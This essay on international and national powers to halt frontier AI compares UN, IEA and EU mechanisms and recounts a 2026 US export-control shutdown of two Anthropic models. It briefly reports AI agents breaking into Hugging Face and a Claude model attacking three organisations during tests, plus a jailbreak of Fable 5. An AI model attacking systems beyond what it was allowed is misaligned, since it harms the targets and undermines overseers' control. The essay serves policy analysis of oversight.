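A state that joins the UN gives the Security Council very broad authority in advance. Under Article 24 of the Charter, members give the Council primary responsibility for peace and security "to ensure prompt and effective action", and agree that it acts on their behalf. Article 25 obliges them to carry out its decisions.

The Council has fifteen members. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten to two-year terms. All fifteen keep a representative at UN headquarters so that the Council can meet at any time. Before it can impose sanctions or authorize force, the Council must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, none of which the Charter defines. A decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it.

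The UN Security Council can act very quickly when its permanent members agree. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The same day, the Council adopted *Resolution 660*, which condemned the invasion and demanded that Iraq withdraw. The vote was 14 to none, with Yemen not taking part. Four days later, the Council ordered every state to stop importing oil and other goods from Iraq and occupied Kuwait. On 25 August, it called on navies in the area to stop ships that might be breaking the embargo.

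The Council took much longer to authorize force. On 29 November, nearly four months after the invasion, it voted to allow force if Iraq had not left Kuwait by 15 January 1991. China abstained, which does not count as a veto. An American-led coalition began bombing on 17 January.

The Council relied on that coalition because it has no army. The Charter's drafters expected states to sign agreements placing troops at the Council's disposal, but no state ever did. In Rwanda in 1994, the lack of troops mattered more than any veto. On 17 May, almost six weeks into the genocide, the Council approved a force of up to 5,500 troops, but governments took nearly six months to supply them, and by then the genocide was long over.

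### The veto and the ways around it

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day, the Council voted on a demand that Russia withdraw, and Russia vetoed it. On 8 December 2023, the United States used its veto to protect an ally, blocking a demand for a ceasefire in Gaza that thirteen of the fifteen members supported. In both cases the Council voted quickly, but the veto prevented it from acting.

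In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, the veto protects each permanent member as fully as a unanimity rule would, while the other 188 member states have accepted that the Council may bind them against their will. The United States and China could therefore each block an order to halt a model built by one of their own companies.

The first of two attempts by states to work around the veto came out of the Korean War. The Council could respond to North Korea's invasion in June 1950 because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. After the Soviet delegate returned in August and began blocking further action, the General Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution on 3 November. When a veto stops the Council, any nine Council members or a majority of UN members can now request an emergency special session of the Assembly, which can meet within 24 hours of the request. Permanent members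 cannot veto a request from the Council, because the Council treats it as procedural. The Assembly can then recommend measures, including the use of force, but cannot order them.

The procedure worked best in the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France, which were about to attack Egypt, vetoed a call for restraint on 30 October. The Assembly called for a ceasefire on 2 November, the fighting stopped within days, and the first UN peacekeepers arrived on 15 November. But American financial pressure on Britain probably did more to end the attack than the Assembly's vote. The Soviet Union ignored the Assembly's call in the same week to withdraw from Hungary.

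The General Assembly is still fairly quick. On 2 March 2022, five days after Russia's veto in the Security Council, it voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia leave Ukraine. It demanded a ceasefire in Gaza four days after the American veto. An assembly of nearly all states can therefore take a position within a week, which weakens the claim that large bodies are always slow. But these votes were only recommendations, the states did not have to agree on how to enforce them, and both wars continued.

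The second attempt, which Liechtenstein led, makes vetoes more embarrassing. Since April 2022, the General Assembly has had to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already meeting in emergency session on the same subject. The state that cast the veto is expected to explain itself, but the debate cannot overturn the veto.

### The oil-sharing treaty of 1974

The IEA's founders had seen a unanimity rule fail in 1973, when Arab producers cut oil supplies and the industrial countries could respond together only if every member of the OECD, their existing organisation, agreed. *The History of the International Energy Agency* (1994), the agency's official account of its first two decades, explains that the founders therefore wanted officials, rather than governments, to make the first decision in the next crisis.

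The *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, which the founders signed in 1974, sets out the procedure:

1. The Secretariat, the IEA's permanent staff, finds that the members have lost, or can reasonably expect to lose, oil equal to at least 7 percent of their normal consumption.
2. A committee of government officials meets within 48 hours to check the data. It has another 48 hours to report to the Governing Board, on which every member sits.
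3. The Board meets within 48 hours of the report. The emergency measures go ahead unless a special majority votes within a further 48 hours to stop or change them.
4. Members have 15 days to put the measures into effect.

Each member must then cut its consumption by 7 percent, or by 10 percent if the loss reaches 12 percent. The members also share the remaining oil under a formula that takes account of the emergency reserves each must hold. Those reserves now have to cover at least 90 days of net imports.

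Suppose the group has only two members, A and B, which each use 100 barrels of oil a day. A imports all its oil, while B produces half of its own, so A must hold a reserve twice as large as B's. An embargo then cuts A's supply by 20 barrels a day and leaves B's unchanged. The group has lost 10 percent of its oil, so each country must cut its consumption to 93 barrels a day. Together they now need 186 barrels and have 180, so they draw the missing 6 from reserves, 4 from A's and 2 from B's. B must also send A 9 barrels a day, which leaves each country with 93.

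The treaty has no formal penalties, but it gives members a reason to keep their reserves full. The formula allocates oil as if each country held the reserve it promised, so one that has let its reserve run down gets no extra oil to make up for the shortfall. An AI treaty would need a comparable benefit to withhold, such as access to advanced chips.

### A vote to stop instead of a vote to start

The voting rule for the oil-sharing system is roughly the opposite of the Security Council's. Under the 2022 version of the treaty, 30 countries have three basic votes each and share another 100 according to how much oil they use. The United States has 45 of the 190 votes and Japan has 17. Stopping the measures requires at least 60 percent of all votes and at least 68 of the 90 basic votes, so at least 23 of the 30 countries must agree. Eight countries can therefore keep the measures in force even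 if the other 22 vote to stop them, and the United States cannot stop the measures alone.

Stopping the measures is even harder when only one country is short of oil, because 27 countries must agree to stop them, however much oil each uses. Four small states could therefore insist that the rest help.

A similar rule for frontier AI would let a halt begin on an expert staff's finding unless about three-quarters of the states voted against it. The host government could not block the halt by itself, and the states could debate it without delaying it much. A mistaken halt would be hard to cancel, however, so each halt would need a short time limit. The United States and China would also have to accept a weaker position than they hold in the Security Council. Oil importers accepted the IEA's rule when each feared being the next target of an embargo, but the hosts of leading AI developers do not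 share that uncertainty.

### Why members have never shared their oil

The system's first serious test came after the Iranian Revolution, when Iran's oil exports virtually stopped in December 1978. The group lost less than 7 percent of its supply, but Sweden lost more than that and in May 1979 asked the others to share. The Board found too little support and sent the request back to the Secretariat, which blamed the shortage partly on a harsh winter, price controls and lower Soviet deliveries. Several oil companies offered to help, and the shortage eased before anyone had to share.

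A year later, the IEA's executive director wrote to the members to explain which losses should count. Losses caused by an embargo or a war would count, but those caused by a strike or ordinary market movements would not, nor would a shortage that would soon end. The Secretariat also had to use judgment in estimating the loss, because it had to forecast how much oil would have arrived without the disruption. The 7 percent figure therefore left more room for discretion than it seemed to.

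In March 1979, IEA members agreed to cut their combined demand by about 2 million barrels a day, or 5 percent, instead of sharing oil. The agreement was not legally binding and did not divide the cut among countries, so nobody could easily hold a government responsible for missing it. Oil prices roughly doubled that year.

The members later developed a looser system in which they agree case by case to release oil from their reserves. A 1984 decision set procedures for this, and in 1995 the Board decided to normally try such measures first, even when a supply loss exceeded 7 percent. The new approach is more flexible, but governments again have to make a political decision before acting, which is what the founders most wanted to avoid.

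### Six releases from the reserves

The IEA counts six of these collective actions, and its *Oil security and emergency response* gives the cause of each. Decision times in the table run from the start of the war or storm.

| Cause | Began | Release agreed or activated | Decision time | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War to free Kuwait | 17 January 1991 | 17 January 1991 | Same day | 2.5 million barrels a day, including savings |
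| Hurricane Katrina | 29 August 2005 | 2 September 2005 | 4 days | 60 million barrels |
| Libyan civil war | February 2011 | 23 June 2011 | About 4 months | 60 million barrels |
| Invasion of Ukraine, first release | 24 February 2022 | 1 March 2022 | 5 days | About 60 million barrels |
| Invasion of Ukraine, second release | 24 February 2022 | 1 April 2022 | 36 days | 120 million barrels |
| Iran war | 28 February 2026 | 11 March 2026 | 11 days | 400 million barrels |

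The fastest oil release was the only one that the members had fully pre-authorized. On 11 January 1991, four days before the Security Council's deadline for Iraq, the Board approved a plan that listed each country's contribution. It authorized the executive director, Helga Steeg, to activate the plan after consulting governments by telephone, and she did so on the day the bombing began. The Board met eleven days later to review the plan and ended it on 6 March, within a week of the end of the fighting. Buyers took only about half of the oil that the United States and Germany offered. Officials thought the offer itself had helped to calm the market, although the coalition's early success in the war probably mattered more.

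Steeg's case was easy because the Council had announced the date of the likely crisis and the governments had spent five months preparing. In 2026, the members had no such plan. The war between the United States and Iran nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day. On 6 March, the IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, said there was "plenty of oil in the market" and no plan for a collective release, according to Argus Media's *IEA's Birol says no plans to release oil stocks yet* (2026). Four days later he called an extraordinary meeting, and the next day all 32 members agreed to the largest release in the IEA's history. Deciding whether the disruption was serious enough for a release took most of the eleven days, and reaching unanimous agreement then took about a day.

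Delivery was far slower. The members had released about 330 million barrels by 15 October, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). That averages 1.5 million barrels a day over seven months, whereas Gulf producers had cut output by at least 10 million barrels a day by mid-March, as the *Oil & Gas Journal* reported at the time. In October, the members agreed to release the rest faster and prioritize diesel. A few days earlier, the G7 countries had promised more oil after President Trump warned that he might otherwise ban American diesel exports, according to Abnett and Hansen's *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (2026).

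The lost output was nearly a tenth of the world's oil demand. The members still may not have passed the 7 percent threshold, which depends on their own losses after other supplies have filled some of the gap. But they chose to release stocks by agreement in the largest supply disruption on record, so they seem unlikely to rely on the formula in any shortage.

The treaty's duty to prepare has lasted much better than its duty to act. When the Iran war began, members held more than 1.2 billion barrels in emergency stocks, and industry held another 600 million under government orders. A numerical trigger for frontier AI might work better if it led to limited steps, such as a meeting within 48 hours and immediate access for outside evaluators. If it led straight to a long halt, governments would have a strong reason to dispute the number, and an AI test score is much easier to dispute than a count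 of missing barrels.

### The UN Emergency Platform

States have recently turned down a much weaker emergency power. In March 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an "Emergency Platform" for shocks that affect many countries and many parts of life at once, such as a severe pandemic, a major cyberattack or a disaster in space. The General Assembly would give him standing authority to convene it when a shock was large enough in scale, severity and reach, though he set no numerical threshold. The platform would bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks and companies for a limited period, without creating a new organisation. It would press them to make and keep commitments but could not issue orders.

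Some governments worried about their sovereignty, overlap with the Security Council and how much the Secretary-General could decide alone. In the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024, member states agreed that the UN should respond better to complex global shocks, but they left out the standing authority. Instead, they asked the Secretary-General to consider improvements within his existing powers, in consultation with them.

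## Who can halt a frontier AI system now, and how fast

No international authority has the job of halting AI systems. For now, a halt depends on the companies that control the computers a system runs on, and on the few governments that can give those companies orders. In June 2026, the US government got two of the most capable models switched off worldwide within a day.

### Developers, cloud companies and governments

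A frontier model usually runs on servers that its developer owns or rents. Users send requests over the internet and never hold the model's weights, so the developer can cut off every user by refusing their requests. Stopping use by its own staff and automated tests takes more work, because many versions may be running at once. In July, OpenAI overlooked one running version for several days.

The companies that own the data centers and chips could also stop a model by shutting down or disconnecting the machines. This would be cruder, since the same machines may be doing other work for the developer. Some of these companies also sell access to the models themselves. When Anthropic brought back the models it had withdrawn in June, it had to restore them separately on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised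 businesses to check whether any supplier could still be sending their requests to a suspended model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

A government with jurisdiction over these companies can order them to act and punish them if they refuse. Very few governments have such jurisdiction. The United States and China together control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to the research group Epoch AI (cited in Nolan 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Brazil could forbid its citizens to use an American model but could not stop it from running in Virginia.

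### Why nobody can recall released weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer halt the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can copy them, share them, run the model on their own hardware and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The copies work without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot disable them and does not know how many there are.

Once a model's weights are published, a government can order the developer and sites such as Hugging Face to take them down, which prevents new downloads from those places. It can also ask cloud companies not to run the model, as after a theft. Because the largest models need many expensive chips, this would stop some users, but not those who own enough hardware or rent it in another country. Published weights can't be recalled like faulty cars, which have registered owners, because thousands of unknown people may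 hold copies. Any effective halt therefore has to come before the release.

### Nine hours on 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

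Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about it during a call on another subject, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

The White House called Anthropic at about 1:00 pm the next day and gave it roughly an hour and a half to disable the models, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. Nobody in government had previously mentioned a national security threat, a source familiar with the company told Fortune (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). The company argued against the demand for several hours. At 5:21 pm, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a license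 before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so it disabled both models for everyone. The models were offline by 10:00 pm, about nine hours after the first call and less than five hours after the letter.

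### An export law and a secret letter

Congress had never passed a law for halting AI models, so Lutnick used export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a license when exports might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Officials can impose that requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation.

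This is broadly a case of pre-authorization, since Congress set the rules in 2018 and left a department to apply them. But lawyers doubted that the rules covered this case. A person who uses Fable 5 over the internet never receives its weights or code, and the department had long treated remote access to software as a service rather than an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's reply as a release of its technology. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. The order also applied to every foreigner, including citizens of close allies, although the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries.

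Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was less critical and thought the legal framework was at least plausible. He thought the case for it was strongest for controls on the weights or on specific dangerous outputs. Even so, the episode fits Posner and Vermeule's account of crises, in which the executive acts first and relies on the old statute that fits most closely.

The order was also hard to reconcile with the president's own policy. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that let developers volunteer new models for government vetting before release. According to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, the executive order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, but the June letter amounted to it.

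Few officials had to agree to the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export license applications but did not have to approve this requirement. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the rules did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

### The reasons given and withheld

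In the letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get hold of the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. He did not explain what had created the risk. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The government did not publish the letter, and the public first read it when Bloomberg obtained a copy four days later.

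The two sides described the danger very differently. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. It later tested several weaker models and reported that they could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too.

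Anthropic had much to gain from that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting it within two days. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Kessler maintained that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". The halt may well have been a false alarm, but outsiders can't judge without seeing that evaluation.

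Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but said it should come with a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued earlier that month that officials should be able to block a model if independent assessors found unacceptable risks.

A process like that would also have protected the government from suspicion. Anthropic was already in court because the administration had blacklisted the company after a dispute about military use of its models. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. American law has barred the Federal Reserve since 2010 from designing an emergency programme for a single firm, but no similar rule prevented Lutnick from singling out Anthropic.

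The order also could not halt every model with the same ability. Anthropic's list of models that reproduced the finding included Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, and a letter from Lutnick could not have shut that model down.

### Users abroad and the end of the halt

Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Most of those abroad lived under governments that had no part in the decision. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had suddenly lost the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that a European Commission spokesperson said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europeans had always known they depended on American technology but had "never really felt"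 it.

Anthropic's older models stayed available, so many users could switch to one of them, but some still suffered. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June and claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion could at least sue in an American court under American law, while a government in Europe or Africa could do little except complain.

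The halt ended through private negotiation. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to find and fix security problems early, work on standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time but also rejected more harmless requests.

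The order still had an effect after the government withdrew it. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary vetting process. Developers that saw a rival lose its best model for 18 days may feel they have to follow the process.

### What made the order fast

Making and carrying out the decision took only nine hours because one government had jurisdiction over Anthropic, the models ran on servers the company could control, and the company obeyed. If Anthropic had refused, officials would have needed a court or the cloud companies to enforce the order, and nobody knows how long that would have taken.

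The order also restricted only who could use the models. It did not stop them from running, and Anthropic's American employees could lawfully have kept using them. A ban on foreign users would not have helped much in the July attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were running inside OpenAI's own tests.

Most of what was missing in June would have taken little time. Lutnick could have given written reasons the next day, set an expiry date, and let an outside body confirm or cancel the order within a week, and the models would still have gone offline that evening. He might reply that describing the jailbreak to dozens of governments would have helped attackers use it. That is a fair reason to keep the technical details confidential until Anthropic had fixed the problem, but not to keep the order itself secret. The June case therefore supports letting a small body make the first decision,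 but gives much less support to excluding other states from everything that follows.

### The European Commission's slower powers

The European Union is the closest example of a group of states sharing a decision right over frontier AI. Its 27 members and the European Parliament adopted the AI Act and assigned enforcement of its rules on general-purpose models to the Commission, which has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

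The European Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can then ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales for ignoring them. A withdrawal would cover only the European market, so an American developer could keep running the model in the United States.

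The procedure gives companies several chances to respond. The Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before making a request. A further regulation, in force since 10 August, covers access to models, the choice of independent experts and companies' written replies to preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Act also borrows procedural rights from an older EU product safety law, as the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains. That law normally gives a company at least ten working days to make its case before an authority acts, but in urgent cases the authority can act without a hearing.

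The first real case has moved slowly. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. In early December, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, it was still assessing their replies, and formal proceedings might begin that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt.

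The delay came from legal doubt and an investigation at an ordinary pace. It did not come from 27 governments trying to agree, because they had already handed the matter to one institution. Both incidents were over before the Commission opened its inquiries, so the delay is not a fair measure of how fast it could act in an emergency.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

American states have mostly focused on requiring developers to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). They have 15 days to report other critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. The EU's voluntary code of practice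 gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

These deadlines help only once the developer knows what has happened. In July, OpenAI announced its part in the break-in two days after it began to investigate, well within New York's limit, but the attack had already been over for a week. Reports also do not stop anything by themselves, although they could give a government elsewhere its first reason to act.

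The European code includes the principle that reporting a serious incident to the authorities is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may make companies more willing to report. Fear of the consequences similarly discourages governments from reporting outbreaks to the WHO.

### China's emergency-response rules

The Chinese government treats AI as a possible source of national emergencies. Its emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency response into four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In September 2025, a national standards committee published guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten types and four severity levels, and call on companies to monitor their models continuously, respond quickly to incidents and assess their response afterwards.

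The state's control is firmest before release, when providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment. Zhang and colleagues point out that the existing rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes, and they consider emergency preparedness underdeveloped. They recommend that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and to commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a dangerous threshold. That would be a form of pre-authorization between the state and its companies, but it would give other countries no say.

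### Three bills and a channel between rivals

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three major frontier AI bills, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, providing the statutory process that Anthropic found missing in June.

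Proposals in Congress differ in how early the government would step in. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time in a field where leading models change every few months. A law of this kind could make American halts more predictable for users abroad, but the United States would still decide when to halt a system.

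After a summit with China in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Few details are public. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not say what these would be.

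A communication channel between Washington and Beijing could be useful even without any power to give orders. If agents from an American company attacked Chinese servers, Beijing might not know whether it faced an accident or an act of war, and a quick message could settle that. Washington could then order the company to stop the agents. But each government would still decide for itself whether to pass on a warning or act on one, and the other 190 or so states would have to rely on those two.

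The table sets out who can act today and what Congress is considering.

| Actor | Power | Trigger | Time to act | Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Switch off models on servers it controls | Its own judgment, or a legal order | Hours for public access; ten days for OpenAI to stop every version in July | Mostly internal |
| Cloud or chip owner | Shut down or disconnect machines | Its contract with the developer, or a legal order | Possibly hours; no clear test yet | Courts |
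| US Commerce Department | Require a license for foreign access | Risk that foreign military intelligence will get the technology | Nine hours in June 2026 | Courts; no review by other departments required |
| European Commission | Ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, with fines | Breach of the AI Act or serious systemic risk | Over four months without formal proceedings in its first case | Company's right to be heard; EU courts |
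| California | Receive incident reports | Critical safety incident | 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk, otherwise 15 days | State enforcement |
| New York, from January 2027 | Receive incident reports | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State enforcement |
| Chinese regulators | Assess public models before release; guide the response to incidents | Planned release, or an incident at one of four levels | Before release; afterwards depends on severity | Companies assess their own response |
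| Proposed US regulator | Block dangerous models | Varies between the three bills | Not yet law; up to 18 months to start under one bill | Depends on the bill |
| US–China channel | Exchange warnings | An AI incident | No public deadline | None announced |

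## Proposed emergency authorities for frontier AI

Researchers have proposed several ways for states to halt a frontier AI system together. Five proposals are detailed enough to compare:

- Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, call for "dormant" treaties and for national crisis powers with triggers set in advance.
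- The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) would have states jointly suspend dangerous experiments and deployments, on the model of the WHO's Emergency Committee.
- Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty. If AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, found an unacceptable risk, states would pause the model's development.
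- A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would create an International Superintelligence Agency.
- Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine AI chips that would run only while other countries kept renewing their licenses.

| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who acts | Trigger | Measures | How the power ends |
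| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dormant treaty and national powers | States draft the treaty; each government defines its own crisis powers | National governments, with safety institutes as technical authorities | Red lines and conditions agreed beforehand | Demands for data, temporary restrictions, international alerts | Restrictions are temporary, but have no set length |
| Joint suspension | The UN General Assembly gives a mandate | States, through a UN platform | A potentially catastrophic or strategic risk | Suspending experiments, halting deployment, freezing funds | No end date |
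| Conditional treaty | Member states; the institutes set the testing threshold | Institutes make the finding and states carry out the pause | An unacceptable risk | A pause in development | When the institutes are satisfied |
| Draft treaty agency | Member states, with one vote each | The agency's Director-General | Waiting would pose a security risk | Tighter limits on training, chip clusters and research | After 30 days, unless a council approves the change |
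| Withheld keys | The countries that agree to put locks on their chips | Any bloc that holds a key | None; each bloc decides for itself | Chips stop when their licenses expire | When the bloc renews the licenses |

### Writing the rules before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the United States and China will accept binding limits until a disaster makes inaction unacceptable. They point out that the Chernobyl accident led to international agreement on nuclear safety, and the 2008 financial crisis led to tougher rules for banks. They want states to have a treaty ready before such a disaster, with the main duties and means of enforcement settled and optional parts for different crises.

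A draft of the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of refrigerant gases that warm the climate, was ready years before governments were willing to agree to it. This saved negotiating time, but the amendment took effect only in January 2019, more than two years after states adopted it. An AI treaty would have to take effect sooner. States could agree to apply it provisionally from the day they signed, which the law of treaties allows.

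Some measures would not need a new treaty. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis procedures to shocks caused by AI. Governments could also give themselves powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. But without a fixed expiry date, temporary restrictions could last for decades, as some American national emergencies have.

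Waiting for a disaster is also risky. *The Closing Window*, a 2026 paper on restraining AI development, warns that once small groups of chips can run a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to find and monitor even those. That might be prohibitively difficult, and never training the model would be far easier. A dormant treaty would therefore come too late if the release of such a model was the crisis that persuaded states to sign it.

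A smaller crisis would leave more time but might not persuade anyone. Five months after the Hugging Face attack, the United States and China had announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but no binding limits.

### From company pauses to safety institutes

An earlier scheme relied on developers instead of states. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the related work and notify its rivals, who would pause similar work too. All of them would resume once they had adequate safeguards.

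Developers have adopted only part of this idea. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each published a policy that links a model's abilities to the precautions it needs. Each policy binds only the company that published it, and no publicly known agreement would require rivals to stop work if one company's model failed a test. OpenAI's shutdown of the models behind the Hugging Face attack covered only its own models.

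According to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in early 2026 that they would favor slower AI development, but they doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

Scholefield and colleagues, who discuss coordinated pausing among other schemes, would give the decision to public bodies. Their proposed treaty would cover any model, military or civilian, trained with more than a set amount of computation. Institutes would test these models at intervals during development and would have to be convinced that the risk was acceptable.

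The institutes would also choose the computation threshold, which would give them a good deal of power. Thresholds in existing proposals for international agreements range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a factor of 10,000. A low threshold would bring many ordinary models under the treaty, while a high one might miss a dangerous model trained efficiently.

A pause would last until the institutes were satisfied, so a dangerous model could not restart just because an order had expired. The treaty would still need deadlines for retesting and a way to appeal, in case an institute was overcautious.

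A more serious weakness is that the most sensitive tests require security-cleared staff and access to a model's inner workings. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run such tests only on models from its own country. The American institute would then judge American models, and other countries would have to accept its results. In early 2025, Scholefield and colleagues could list institutes in only seven jurisdictions, so most states would have a vote on the treaty but no part in the finding that triggered a pause. Regional institutes, which the paper mentions as a way to help states without their own, would partly fix this.

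Governments would also need evidence that they all found convincing. One suggestion in the paper, from the researcher Righetti, is to work backwards from a test that would clearly justify a pause, such as a randomized trial of whether novices could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such a trial could take weeks or months, so it would suit testing before release better than an emergency.

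### Who would give the order

The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the group behind its report. Their proposal is the broadest of the five because its mandate would come from the UN General Assembly, where all 193 members vote. The group cites a UN finding that 118 of those members had taken no part in any of seven major international initiatives on AI.

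But they do not name anyone who would decide that a risk was serious enough to trigger the emergency mechanism. The WHO's Emergency Committee would not be much help as a model, because it can only advise. The report suggests that international conventions might gradually create binding duties. If those duties included freezing funds, the conventions would also need a right of appeal, or they would repeat the Security Council's mistake with its blacklist.

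The draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It is much more specific. Every member state would have one vote in a conference that met at least once a year. The conference would elect ten members of a fifteen-seat Executive Council, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other seats. The Council would appoint the Director-General to a four-year term by a two-thirds majority and could dismiss them by the same majority.

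In an emergency, the Director-General could immediately change the limit on computation for training, the size of the chip clusters that the treaty covers, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Council members would try to reach consensus for 24 hours and then vote. No state would have a veto, and if all fifteen members voted, eight could keep the change in force.

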